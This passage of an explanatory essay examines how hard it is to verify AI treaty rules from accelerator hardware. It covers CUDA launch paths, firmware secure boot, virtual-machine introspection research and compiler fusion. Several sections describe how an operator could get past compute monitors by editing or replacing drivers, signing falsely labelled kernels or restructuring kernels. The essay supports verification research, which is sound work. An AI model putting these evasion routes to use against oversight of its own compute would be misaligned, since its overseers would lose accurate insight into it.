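# The semantic gap between what an AI chip executes and what a rule about AI models means

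## From a named model to instructions on a chip

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and companies train and run nearly all large AI models on chips like these. Because few firms can make these chips and a large model needs thousands of them, several proposals for AI treaties and regulation would use the chips to check compliance. An operator would run the chips, and a verifier, perhaps an inspectorate or another state, would check whether the operator follows the rules.

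Rules about AI models might cap the computing that goes into a training run or require safety tests before an operator offers a model to the public. An accelerator receives kernels, which are compiled programs that each do a piece of arithmetic, and the memory addresses of the numbers to work on. These instructions don't refer to models, training runs or public releases.

At present, only the operator can easily connect what a chip executes to a named model. The manufacturer is in a poor position to help, since GPU designers have little data from the field about the software that customers run (McDougall, Wadle and colleagues, *IPU*, 2023). Yet most rules depend on this connection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, argue that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, since a verifier has to identify which models, data and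 code the operator used. Computer-security researchers use the term "semantic gap" for this kind of distance between the low-level state a monitor can observe and the high-level facts it is meant to establish. The size of the gap depends on what happens to a model as it is turned into instructions for the chip.

### Training and inference as arithmetic

A large language model is a stack of nearly identical transformer layers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer updates these vectors in two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Most of the arithmetic in both parts is multiplying the token vectors by matrices of weights, the numbers set during training.

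One of these multiplications will serve as the example from here on. Suppose a layer uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and is processing 2,048 tokens. Stacked as rows, the vectors form a matrix X of size 2,048 × 4,096. Attention begins by computing a "query" vector for every token:

Q = XW, where W is a weight matrix of size 4,096 × 4,096.

Each number in Q is a sum of 4,096 products, so the whole multiplication takes 2,048 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 34 billion, multiply-and-add operations. Two other weight matrices produce a "key" and a "value" for each token in the same way. The layer compares queries with keys to calculate how much each token draws on each other token, then averages the values in those proportions. Another matrix maps the result back to the original vector size, and the feed-forward part then applies two or three more matrices.

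A forward pass works through all the layers from first to last. Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, consists only of forward passes and has two phases. During prompt processing, the chip works on all the tokens of the user's text together, so X has many rows. During token generation, the model produces its answer one token per forward pass. The software keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them, so X has only one row for each conversation in progress. With 64 conversations running together, the query multiplication shrinks from 34 billion operations to about 1 billion, though W is the same matrix.

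A training step starts with a forward pass too. The software compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next in the text and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions were. The backward pass then works through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss. In the example, let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Q. The gradient for the weights is then XᵀG, and the gradient passed back to the earlier layers is GWᵀ, where the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. Each of these matrix multiplications takes the same 34 billion operations as the one in the forward pass, so a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass.

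The weight update comes last. In the simplest version, the software subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. Most training software also keeps running averages of past gradients, so the update reads and writes several arrays as large as the weights. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times, usually across many chips that exchange gradients.

Training and inference both compute XW, so neither can be identified from that kernel alone. They differ in the sequence of operations around it and in whether W changes afterwards.

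### From framework code to a kernel

Engineers write models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, usually in Python. The weight matrix in our example might be called `model.layers.17.self_attn.q_proj`, meaning the query matrix in the attention part of layer 17. The code around it includes the names of the model and dataset and the number of training steps. Everything that a rule about training runs refers to is here in readable form, but engineers can name things whatever they like.

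The framework turns this code into operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. By default, PyTorch runs each operation as the Python code reaches it. With its compiler switched on, it first records a computation graph, and engineers who use JAX usually record a graph of the whole training step. Each node in a graph is an operation, and each edge is a tensor with a shape and a number format. The example becomes a node for a matrix multiplication of a 2,048 × 4,096 tensor by a 4,096 × 4,096 tensor in 16-bit floating point. The layer name is kept at most as a note for debugging. A graph of a whole training step is still recognizable as one, because it includes the backward pass and the operations that update the weights.

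A compiler then translates the graph step by step towards machine instructions, a process called lowering. It may merge several operations into a single kernel (fusion), which erases the boundaries between them. For large matrix multiplications, the software often calls a vendor's library of tuned kernels, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS. The call passes the matrices' sizes, number format and starting addresses, and the library picks a kernel that suits the sizes. Nothing in the call identifies it as part of attention, or as AI at all. A physics simulation that multiplied two matrices of the same size and format could make an identical call.

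It is easiest to see what a kernel looks like, and what happens when a program launches one, in a small example. In *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* (2026), Finn, an engineer at Doubleword, follows a kernel that adds two lists of 1,048,576 numbers on an RTX 4090. This is a consumer card, but it uses the same programming system, CUDA, as NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Some of the account rests on reverse engineering, because part of NVIDIA's driver is closed source.

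NVIDIA's compiler works in two stages. It first produces PTX, which NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 9.0* defines as an instruction set for a virtual machine. PTX code can use any number of registers (storage slots for single values) because it isn't tied to a particular chip. At this level, the *User Guide for NVPTX Back-end* of LLVM, an open-source compiler project, distinguishes kernels, which the host computer's code can call, from "device functions", which only code already on the GPU can call. The second stage turns PTX into SASS, the machine code of one chip generation. In Finn's example, this stage reduced about ten PTX registers to seven real ones and combined the separate instructions for computing an address into one.

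The finished program file holds both the PTX and the SASS. If an operator runs it on a newer chip that can't execute the SASS, the driver compiles the PTX again for that chip, so the same kernel can exist as different machine code on different machines. The file also stores the kernel's name in an encoded form, `_Z4vaddPKfS0_Pfi`, which combines the programmer's name, "vadd", with codes for the types of its inputs (pointers to numbers and one integer).

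### From the driver to the arithmetic units

The driver is the software that lets programs on the host computer use the GPU. NVIDIA's driver has two parts. Programs directly call the user-mode part, a library named `libcuda`. The kernel-mode part, `nvidia.ko`, runs inside the operating-system kernel.

To start work, a program makes a launch call to the user-mode driver. The calls listed in NVIDIA's *Execution Control* take a handle to the kernel, the number of parallel threads and their grouping, and the kernel's parameters. The software needs the kernel's name only to look up the handle. The driver then writes a launch descriptor, which Finn found to be a 256-byte structure called the Queue Meta Data. It contains the thread counts, the registers and shared memory that the kernel needs, and the locations of the machine code and parameters. In Finn's dump, the descriptor contained the numbers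 4,096 and 256 because the program had asked for 4,096 blocks of 256 threads. The kernel's parameters were three addresses and the integer 1,048,576. That integer is the length of the lists, but it has no label, so someone reading the memory would have to work out its meaning from the instructions that use it.

The driver puts the descriptor into a command buffer, a region of the host's memory that the GPU can read. It then writes to a GPU register called the doorbell. In response, the GPU's host engine fetches the command and passes the descriptor to the compute work distributor, which spreads the threads over the chip. Together, these two units act as what engineers generically call a command processor, hardware that reads commands and starts kernels. Mesa's *Hardware docs*, from an open-source graphics driver project, describe distinct "subchannels" that separate commands for the 3D graphics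 engine from commands for the compute engine. No such label separates AI kernels from other compute kernels.

The user-mode driver writes its launch commands directly into memory it has already mapped, without calling the operating system. Finn counted 948 calls to the kernel-mode driver during the small program, almost all of them for one-time set-up. The kernel-mode driver helps allocate memory and open command channels, but individual launches then bypass it. A monitor that logged only requests to `nvidia.ko` would therefore record allocations but miss most kernel launches.

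Firmware is software that runs on small processors inside the chip. On recent NVIDIA GPUs the main one is the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, the GSP takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host, and GPUs from the Turing generation of 2018 onwards use it by default. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA engineers describing their driver as split between a host portion and a GSP portion. In Finn's reconstruction, the GSP plays no part in a launch, which travels from the command buffer to the host engine to the work distributor.

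The arithmetic units are below the command processor. The RTX 4090 has 128 processors called streaming multiprocessors, each of which runs threads in groups of 32 that execute SASS instructions together. The chips also have special circuits for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores. On Blackwell, NVIDIA's data-centre generation from 2024, the tensor cores execute an instruction named `tcgen05.mma`. *Blackwell Tensor Core*, a tutorial from the machine-learning compiler community MLC, explains that one thread issues the instruction and the hardware multiplies two small tiles of the matrices, A and B. The hardware then either stores the product or adds it to a tile that is already there. The instruction specifies the tile sizes, the number formats and the locations of the tiles. *NVIDIA Rubin*, part of the manual for Triton, a language for writing kernels, lists operations of the same family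 for Blackwell's successor.

In the tutorial's default case, one instruction multiplies a 128 × 16 tile by a 16 × 16 tile, which takes 32,768 multiply-and-add operations. The query multiplication from layer 17 would take 1,048,576 such instructions, or 65,536 with the widest tile the hardware allows in this mode, which has 256 columns instead of 16. The chip builds up each output tile over 256 instructions. The first stores its product, and the other 255 add to it. Anyone who could count these instructions could work out that the inner dimension of the matrices is 4,096 (256 steps of 16), but the instructions don't include the labels "query" or "layer 17".

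The hardware can also count events as it runs. When Finn ran the vector addition under NVIDIA's profiler, the kernel took 10.78 microseconds, kept the memory at 79.65% of its peak speed and issued instructions only 5.17% of the time. An engineer can tell from these numbers that the kernel spent most of its time waiting for data, but many other memory-bound kernels could produce the same numbers.

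How much an outside verifier could read at this level depends partly on what NVIDIA publishes. It has a public manual for PTX but not for the scheduling bits inside SASS instructions, and Finn relied on layouts that other researchers had worked out by experiment. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* describes a mix of official and reverse-engineered information. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Dissecting Nvidia Blackwell*, complain that no detailed whitepaper exists for the data-centre version of the chip.

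A TPU does similar arithmetic to a GPU, but Google's XLA compiler usually takes the graph of an entire training step, plans all the operations in advance and emits one large program. The host launches that program once per step, whereas a GPU might receive thousands of separate kernels. An observer therefore learns much less from a list of launches on a TPU, and has to look for the model's layers inside the compiled program.

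| Layer | What a reader finds there on an NVIDIA data-centre GPU | The counterpart on a TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Framework code | Model name, layer names, dataset, training loop | The same |
| Computation graph | Operations, tensor shapes, number formats; layer names only as debugging notes | The same, usually for a whole training step |
| Compiler and vendor library | Matrix sizes, number formats, addresses, choice of kernel | A plan for all operations in the graph |
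| Compiled program | Kernel names, input types, PTX and SASS instructions | One program for the step, with a name for the whole |
| User-mode driver | Kernel handle, thread counts, parameters | Program handle, addresses of inputs and outputs |
| Kernel-mode driver | Memory allocations and command channels | Memory and device set-up |
| Firmware | State of the chip and its configuration | State of the chip and its configuration |
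| Command processor | Thread counts, code address, parameter address | Start of a program, code address |
| Arithmetic units | Instructions, tile sizes, number formats, addresses, the numbers themselves, event counts | Instructions for a matrix unit, addresses, the numbers themselves, event counts |

### What the operator can replace and what the manufacturer signs

The readable names in the upper rows of the table come from software that the operator controls. An operator can write its own framework, compiler or kernels, and large AI companies do. Finn's kernel was a few lines of home-made code, and no stage of the launch checked who had written it.

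The driver is not much harder to change. `libcuda` is closed source, but Finn used a small library to intercept the driver's memory-mapping calls and so find and print the launch commands. An operator could use the same method to change calls instead of recording them. An operator can edit the kernel-mode part directly, because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its open kernel modules with every driver release, with build instructions and under licences that permit modification. Blackwell and later chips run only with these open modules. An operator could delete an unwanted check from that code and recompile the driver. The operator could also use another driver altogether, since the Linux project is developing one called nova-core.

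The GPU does check its firmware before running it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a dedicated security processor on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs starts from read-only memory as soon as the chip has power. The driver sends it the location of a first piece of firmware, along with a hash (a short digital fingerprint), a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then authenticates and starts the GSP's software. Because the driver supplies the key, this keeps out other people's firmware only if the chip also has its own record of which key to accept, a step the documentation leaves out. The previous generation, Ampere, uses a longer chain. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, hardware verifies a small, highly privileged program,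 which verifies the GSP's firmware before running it.

The operator has some control over the signed layer. Software can use the security processor to read and change settings such as error correction or confidential computing, a mode that protects data on the chip from the host. NVIDIA also documents a driver setting that turns GSP firmware off. That setting should not be available on current data-centre chips, because only NVIDIA's open kernel modules support those chips, and the modules depend on the GSP.

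So the lowest layer of software that NVIDIA vouches for manages the chip but, as shipped, has no information about the model. A verifier could ask for trustworthy software at that level with access to kernels and memory, but access alone would not be enough. The verifier would still need a way to use that software to determine which code the chip is running and where the model and its data are, even if the operator has tried to obscure them. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

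## The semantic gap in virtual machine introspection

A verifier who can read a chip's memory but can't tell what the bytes stand for has a problem that computer-security researchers have studied for 25 years in virtual machines on ordinary computers. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and a program called a hypervisor runs one or more of them on a single physical machine. The operating system inside a virtual machine, known as the guest, manages files and programs as though it had its own hardware, but the hypervisor handles only processor registers, pages of memory, disk blocks and signals from devices.

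### Security services below the operating system

In 2001 two computer scientists at the University of Michigan proposed moving almost all software into virtual machines, so that security services could run beneath it, in the hypervisor that manages those machines. An intruder who takes over an operating system can switch off any logging or virus scanning that runs inside it. A logger in the hypervisor would be harder to reach, because a hypervisor is a much smaller program with fewer flaws to exploit. *SoK*, a 2014 survey of the field by Jain, Baig and colleagues, puts the Linux kernel at 12 million lines of code and the Xen hypervisor at half a million. Between 2006 and early 2014, 903 vulnerabilities were publicly documented in Linux and 24 in Xen.

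The Michigan researchers expected two difficulties. Virtual machines run more slowly than real ones, and a hypervisor works below the level at which people think about security. They called the second difficulty the semantic gap. To check a file for tampering, for example, a service must know how the guest lays out files on disk, because the hypervisor handles only disk blocks.

Some services don't have to bridge the semantic gap. If the hypervisor logs every outside input and its exact timing, an investigator can later replay the whole machine without the hypervisor having to identify files. Crude patterns can also be informative. For example, a burst of heavy computing just after the machine reads the disk blocks that hold passwords suggests that someone is trying to crack them. The researchers thought other services would have to reconstruct the guest's concepts from hardware activity,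 and that this might be impossible once an intruder had modified the operating system.

Garfinkel and Rosenblum, in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003), built a working system on this idea and named the method virtual machine introspection (VMI). They wanted to escape a trade-off. An intrusion detector inside a computer has access to everything that happens there, but an intruder can disable it. A detector on the network is harder to disable but can examine only the traffic. Moving the detector outside the virtual machine gives it both access and protection, thanks to three properties of hypervisors:

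- Isolation: software in the guest can't modify the detector.
- Inspection: the hypervisor can read all of the guest's registers, memory and device state.
- Interposition: the hypervisor can step in when the guest performs certain operations, such as writing to a protected page of memory.

The Livewire prototype kept its information about Linux in one component, the "OS interface library". The library was adapted from `crash`, an existing tool for examining Linux after a failure, and got that information from debugging data that the compiler had stored with the kernel. With this library, most of Livewire's periodic checks needed fewer than 50 lines of Python. One of these, the "lie detector", fetched lists of processes and network connections from the guest's own utilities, compared them with what the library found in memory, and reported any difference.

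### Listing the running processes

Suppose an administrator wants to know which programs are running in a Linux guest. Inside the guest, the `ps` command lists them. From outside, the monitor has to build the list from the guest's memory. For each process, or running program, Linux keeps a record called a `task_struct`, which had more than 50 fields in Linux 3.10, including the process's number and name. One field holds the address of the next record, linking the records in a ring.

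The monitor first needs the address of one record. The symbol table that the compiler produces with the operating-system kernel gives the address of `init_task`, the record where the ring starts. This address is virtual, and the processor converts virtual addresses to physical ones by looking them up in page tables, which are themselves in memory. On Intel-type processors, the cr3 register holds the physical address of the top-level table, so the monitor can read cr3 and do the same lookup. The monitor also needs the record's layout, meaning the distance of each field from the start of the record.

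To use made-up numbers, suppose `init_task` starts at address 50,000 and this build of Linux puts the link to the next record at byte 1,000 of each record, the process number at byte 1,200 and the name at byte 1,800. The monitor reads address 51,000 and finds the value 83,000. In Linux each link points to the link field of the next record, so that record starts 1,000 bytes earlier, at 82,000. The monitor then reads 384 at address 83,200 and the hexadecimal bytes 73 73 68 64 at address 83,800. Those bytes are the character codes for "sshd", a program that accepts remote logins, so process 384 is sshd. The monitor continues around the ring until it is back at `init_task`.

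All of this depends on the layout. If a new release adds an eight-byte field near the start of the record, the process number moves to byte 1,208. A monitor with the old layout will still read byte 1,200 and report whatever is there as a process number, and nothing in memory will show the mistake. The integer 1,048,576 in Finn's GPU launch was similarly hard to interpret because it was a length without a label. There are also many records to interpret. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 core data structures of 231 types in one running copy of Linux. A monitor that reads memory while the guest is halfway through an update can also find links that make no sense, so some monitors take snapshots only when no update is under way.

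### Where the layouts come from

At first, experts wrote introspection tools by hand after studying one version of an operating system in detail. These tools need frequent updates because a new version of Linux comes out every two or three months, corrections to older versions come out every few weeks, and even a different compiler can change the layout of a data structure. Researchers therefore looked for ways to get the necessary knowledge automatically, some by analysing the operating system's source code.

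*Virtuoso* (Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues, 2011) extracts the knowledge needed to interpret a guest's memory from the operating system's compiled code. Linux, for example, contains instructions that find the current process's number, because any program can request it by calling `getpid()`. A developer runs a small program that makes this call in a clean copy of the guest, while Virtuoso records every instruction the machine executes. Virtuoso then works backwards from the answer and keeps only the instructions that contributed to it, a technique called dynamic slicing. It translates these instructions into a program that runs outside the guest and reads the guest's memory. On Windows XP, Virtuoso reduced the recording for the process number from 3,549 elementary operations to 12. It reduced a tool that lists all processes from 302,082 operations to 75,141.

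The team generated 17 tools for Windows, Linux and Haiku, an obscure operating system whose internals no one on the team knew. Sixteen worked correctly from a single recording. The other, which reads the time on Haiku, needed a processor clock value that a memory image doesn't contain.

A recording covers only the path the code took, so Virtuoso can merge several recordings into one tool. The team recorded the Windows process lister 24 times, once every five minutes, and found that tools built from more recordings succeeded more often on the remaining memory images. But a tool's quality also depended on what the system was doing during training. A tool built from the first recording alone succeeded on all 24 images in a second test set. Windows works out a process's name the first time a program requests it and then stores the result, and only that early recording included the code that works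 it out.

Fu and Lin removed the training step in *Space Traveling across VM* (2012). Their system, VMST, runs a trusted copy of the guest's operating system in a second virtual machine, along with ordinary utilities such as `ps`. When `ps` requests information about processes, VMST runs only the trusted copy's code but redirects the relevant reads of operating-system data to the monitored guest's memory.

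Choosing which reads to redirect is difficult. The trusted copy must handle its own hardware signals and keep its own stack, the memory that holds function return addresses, or it will crash. VMST therefore redirects data only while the trusted copy is carrying out a relevant request. Fu and Lin tested it with 15 common utilities on 20 versions of the Linux kernel and measured an average overhead of 9.3 times the normal running time.

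These methods all rely on unverified assumptions about the guest. Hand-written tools assume that the guest uses its records as the expert expects. Virtuoso and VMST need a clean copy of the operating system that behaves as the monitored one does, and Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that malicious changes to the guest's data structures or algorithms can still produce wrong results. Other researchers have placed a small reporting program inside the guest and used the hypervisor to protect it from modification. This avoids rebuilding the records from outside, but most such programs depend on the guest's operating system for accurate information.

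### The weak gap and the strong gap

Jain and colleagues argued that researchers were using "semantic gap" for two problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of building introspection tools, which they considered largely solved by 2014. The strong semantic gap is the problem of defending against an adversarial, untrusted guest operating system, and they knew of no solution. A solution would not assume that the guest was benign during training, or rely on inferences from the guest's source code without checking them while the guest runs.

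They criticized the field for reintroducing the trust it had set out to remove. Researchers moved the monitor out of the guest because they didn't trust the guest's operating system, but then built monitors that give correct answers only if that operating system stores its data in the expected way. A guest can present false structures, which are well-formed records that don't match what the machine is doing. A monitor may decode every field correctly and still produce a false result.

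The assumption is often reasonable because an administrator usually installs a clean operating system before an intruder arrives. The hypervisor can then protect the kernel's code from modification, which keeps much of the monitor's information accurate. Jain and colleagues accept this, but they want researchers to state the assumption explicitly.

They also found weaknesses in how monitors track activity over time. Many tools scan memory periodically, and a scan can take from tens of milliseconds to several minutes, so they can miss brief events between scans. A single snapshot also can't reveal a fact that depends on a sequence of operations. This matters a lot for AI, because detecting training requires checking whether W changes, and one snapshot contains only one version of W.

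One way to make progress without trusting the guest is to look for contradictions. Lycosid, for instance, compared the page-table address in the cr3 register with the address in the record of the process that was supposedly running. If the two differ, something is wrong. Jain and colleagues suggested looking for such inconsistencies throughout a guest's lifetime.

### Machine learning and confidential virtual machines

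In *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis*, Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer (2025) used machine learning instead of hand-made rules to interpret memory. They first searched the memory of OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure remote connections, for the data structures that hold encryption keys. Their simplest classifier received only slices of raw memory. They then added counts of text characters and zero bytes, the headers that mark the start of each allocated block, and a graph of which blocks hold pointers to which others. They also used such features to classify pointers to operating-system data in complete memory images of virtual machines.

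With more of this metadata, all the methods reached an F1 score above 80%. The F1 score combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and 100% is perfect. This result concerns the weak gap, because the classifiers learn from labelled examples and somebody must already know the layout of the software that produced those examples.

Cloud companies have begun to offer confidential virtual machines, in which the hardware encrypts the guest's memory and prevents the hypervisor from reading it. Customers like this because they no longer have to trust the cloud company with their data, but it also disables every introspection method that works through the hypervisor.

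Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) responded in *RealmEye* by moving the monitor into firmware. In Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a small trusted program called the Realm Management Monitor manages the confidential guests and has access to their memory. RealmEye adds introspection to that program. The guest's owner can request a scan and receives an encrypted 16-byte result containing a process count and a status code. The firmware can also scan at times it chooses, so a dishonest hypervisor can't warn an intruder in advance.

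RealmEye lists processes by following the same ring of records as in the example above. For 50 processes this took about 1.16 million processor cycles, nearly all for 250 address lookups at roughly 4,500 cycles each. No commercial hardware with this architecture was available, so the figures come from a simulator, which doesn't model memory caches. A second check finds the table of functions that programs use to make requests of the operating system and tests whether each address in it points to genuine operating-system code. The two checks detected both techniques used by Diamorphine, a publicly available rootkit (software that hides an intruder's activity).

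Qu and colleagues claim that the results remain trustworthy even if a rootkit fully controls the guest's operating system. Their test is much weaker than that claim, because the rootkit Diamorphine changes the answers that programs receive but leaves the operating system's own process records intact. RealmEye reads those records using a layout taken from the guest's compiled kernel. To find the function table, it starts from a register holding the address of the code that handles exceptions, which the paper describes as impossible to forge from inside the guest. The address has to lead to working code because the processor uses it, but the guest's kernel writes it into the register. RealmEye therefore restores a monitor's access to memory but does not close the strong gap.

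### From a guest to an AI operator

The biggest difference between inspecting a virtual machine and verifying a treaty is who might be cheating. In most introspection research, the machine's owner wants the inspection and an intruder tries to avoid it. Under a treaty, the operator may have something to hide, and it controls nearly all the software from the first day. The verifier has no clean copy of that software to learn from unless the operator supplies one. If the operator is honest, the verifier faces only the weak gap, but a treaty exists partly because the parties can't assume honesty. Treaty verification therefore has to deal from the start with the strong gap, which introspection researchers have left open.

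### Do accelerator programs share any structures?

Introspection works as well as it does because many machines run the same operating system. The layout of the kernel's data structures can change between Linux releases, but anyone can look up the definition of a `task_struct`, and every Linux machine has a ring of them. AI programs have no equivalent shared structure. Two operators' training programs may arrange and name their tensors differently, and no address leads to a list of the models in memory the way `init_task` leads to the list of processes.

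The launch descriptor, the command buffer and the instruction set are lower-level features that accelerator programs do have in common, because they depend on the chip generation and not on who wrote the program. They are closer to a virtual machine's registers and page tables than to its process records. Like the cr3 register, they give the verifier a place to start, but they don't provide the equivalent of a process list.

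The automatic methods have trouble for the same reason. Virtuoso records how the system finds an answer, so it needs a call that returns the right one. CUDA has calls that return a chip's name or its free memory, but none that return the name of the model or whether the program is training it. VMST needs a trusted copy of the software that gives the data its meaning. For a popular framework such as PyTorch, a verifier could obtain a copy and learn how the framework keeps its records on the host computer. This would help with operators who use the standard version and don't mind the verifier knowing that.

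The size of accelerator workloads helps a verifier. An intruder's hidden process may use a tiny part of a machine's memory and almost no computing time, but a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy. An operator can rename and rearrange this work but can't easily make it small. The verifier might therefore need only rough regularities, as in the password-cracking example from 2001. Several research groups have measured how much such regularities reveal about a model.

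### May the monitor read everything?

Garfinkel and Rosenblum saw the detector's access to all of the guest's state as a strength of introspection. On an AI chip, that state includes the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. It may also include users' private text. An operator would be unlikely to let a rival country's inspectors read all this, so a treaty monitor has to establish facts about memory without revealing its contents to them.

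A monitor could read everything and report almost nothing, as RealmEye does with its 16 bytes. The operator would then have to trust the monitor not to leak the weights, and the verifier would have to trust that its reports are accurate. In RealmEye this is fairly easy, because the same person owns the secrets and receives the report.

Another option is a monitor that records sizes, addresses and writes but never contents. The example matrix W has 4,096 × 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, so it fills about 33.5 million bytes. The monitor could record that the chip wrote to all of those bytes after every backward pass, which would be good evidence of a weight update, but it would first have to locate the bytes that hold W.

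Even small amounts of metadata can reveal sensitive information. Jain and colleagues cite Patagonix, an introspection system that identified programs by looking up their hashes in an outside database. These lookups disclosed what its users were running. A list of kernel hashes could similarly reveal which software an AI company uses.

A hypervisor can interpose as well as read, meaning that it can stop an operation before it takes effect. Jain and colleagues found that every introspection system that prevents violations, rather than detecting them later, relies on protecting memory in this way. On an NVIDIA GPU as shipped, kernel launches bypass both the kernel-mode driver and the GSP firmware, so a monitor in either place can't block them. Detecting violations afterward may be enough for many treaty rules. For example, a limit on the computing in a training run doesn't require stopping the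 first kernel.

Qu and colleagues describe two projects, CAGE and ACAI, that extend Arm's confidential computing protections to GPUs and other accelerators. Both are designed to keep outsiders from accessing the data, and neither provides introspection.

### What would bind a GPU workload to the truth?

A monitor can rely on page tables because the processor relies on them too. If a guest filled its page tables with false addresses, its own programs would read the wrong memory and fail. Some researchers have looked for the same property in ordinary records by changing a record's fields one at a time to see which changes crash the operating system. They then built detection rules from the values that an intruder can't falsify without breaking the system. Jain and colleagues call these rules robust signatures.

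In an operating system, this kind of guarantee comes close to what the administrator wants to know. Fu and Lin note that each process has its own page tables and therefore its own cr3 value. A hypervisor can thus estimate how many processes are running by watching cr3, without consulting any records.

A GPU also needs some correct values to run properly, such as thread counts, the code address and tile sizes. But those values show only that the chip multiplied two matrices of a certain size. The hardware does not use a model's name or the word "training", so a false label does not affect the computation.

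Digital signatures don't close this gap. A signature proves that content hasn't changed since someone with a particular key signed it. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) examines 75 security incidents in which something passed a correctly working check and still caused harm. In the SolarWinds attack, the update had a valid signature, but this didn't show that the company had built it from the intended source code. Similarly, if an operator signed a kernel and labelled it "inference", the signature would establish only that the label came from the operator.

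The purpose of the computation is a better constraint on the operator. An operator who wants a trained model has to obtain some form of gradient and write changed weights to memory, so these steps might serve as robust signatures for training. Researchers could search for more signatures as they did with operating systems, by altering a training run and checking whether it still produces a useful model. The constraint would be looser, though, because a training run can tolerate approximate arithmetic and many different ways of updating the weights, whereas a false page-table entry can crash a program immediately.

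A treaty can also require operators to change their software. Introspection researchers have usually tried to avoid requiring changes to the guest, but Jain and colleagues recommend considering it. Their example is InkTag, a system in which the guest's operating system must explain each relevant change to the page tables and the hypervisor checks the explanation against the actual change. This approach, called paraverification, works in InkTag because a trusted application tells the hypervisor what it requested, so the hypervisor can compare the explanation with the request. On an accelerator, the operator writes both the application and the explanation, so the verifier would need an independent way to test them, such as rerunning part of the declared work.

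## How compilers and custom kernels remove a model's structure

Even an operator with nothing to hide runs software that removes most of a model's structure before the chip starts work, because compilers and kernel developers optimize for speed. On a modern GPU, fetching numbers from main memory often takes longer than the arithmetic on them, and each kernel launch adds a small delay. The software therefore merges steps, keeps intermediate results out of main memory and drops whatever the hardware doesn't need.

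### What each lowering step discards

XLA is an easy compiler to follow because its developers document its stages with an example. OpenXLA, the open-source project that maintains the compiler, starts its *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* with a short function that multiplies matrices `a` and `b`, scales the result by 0.125 and flips its sign.

Recording the function as a graph replaces the matrix names `a` and `b` with "Arg_0.1" and "Arg_1.2" but keeps the matrices' sizes (1,024 × 512 and 512 × 2,048) and number formats. If the engineers want to spread the work over several chips, a partitioner then rewrites the graph so that each chip handles only a share of the matrices and exchanges data with the others.

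Next, the compiler chooses whether to store each matrix in memory row by row or column by column. This removes most transposes, the operations that swap a matrix's rows and columns. An engineer may have written a transpose as a separate operation, but XLA usually just records that the matrix is to be read in the other order.

Fusion comes after that, and OpenXLA calls it the compiler's most important optimisation. The example has four matrix operations: converting `a` from 8-bit integers to 16-bit floating point, multiplying, scaling and flipping the sign. XLA merges all four into one fusion, which it always compiles to one kernel. The intermediate results stay in registers or on-chip memory and never reach main memory. The compiler also adds conversions to 32-bit numbers and back to 16-bit, so the kernel contains steps no engineer wrote. Its label, `triton_gemm_dot`, records the matrix multiplication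 (abbreviated "GEMM") but not the scaling or the sign change.

Finally, XLA plans the program's memory and produces the machine code. It tries to minimize memory use, so one region may hold several unrelated tensors during one training step. Calls to NVIDIA's libraries often prevent the more complex fusions, so the choice between a library call and a generated kernel also affects which operations remain separate.

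### A small block before and after compilation

PyTorch's compiler fuses operations in a similar way. PyTorch (2026) gives the example of multiplying two tensors (arrays of numbers) element by element, adding a third, and applying the sigmoid function, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Without the compiler, the GPU runs three kernels, which together read five tensors from main memory and write three. The compiler produces one kernel that reads three tensors and writes one.

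The fused kernel is named `triton_poi_fused_add_mul_sigmoid_0`. The name helps a reader unless the operator changes it, although it lists addition before multiplication and the kernel multiplies first.

A typical piece of a neural network is larger. Suppose a block multiplies X by W, adds a bias (a learned constant for each column), applies the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and normalises the output. Normalising divides each token's vector by its typical size, in four operations: square the numbers, average them, take one over the square root, and multiply the vector by the result. The block has seven operations in total.

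The number of kernels depends on the compiler's settings. *Inductor Fusion Heuristics*, an independent guide by jvoltci, reports that PyTorch's compiler puts a matrix multiplication in its own kernel by default. A slower compilation mode, `max-autotune`, attaches simple operations such as the bias and the activation to the end of the multiplication. Applying these rules to the block gives the counts below. They are minimums, since the compiler may split the normalisation further.

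| How the block runs | Kernels | What each kernel contains |
|---|---|---|
| Without a compiler | 7 | One operation each |
| Compiler, default mode | 2 | Multiplication / bias, activation and normalisation |
| Compiler, `max-autotune` mode | 2 | Multiplication, bias and activation / normalisation |
| Hand-written kernel | 1 | The whole block |

Both compiler modes produce two kernels but split the operations between the kernels at different points. A monitor trained to recognise "a multiplication followed by a kernel that adds and clips" would detect the block in default mode and miss it in the other mode, even though the source code, weights and chip are the same.

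These kernels can't be looked up in a fixed catalogue either, because the compiler generates nearly all of them from scratch, as PyTorch's engineers explain in the developer-forum discussion *TorchInductor*. The main exceptions are matrix multiplication and convolution, for which the compiler fills in templates.

### Attention as one kernel

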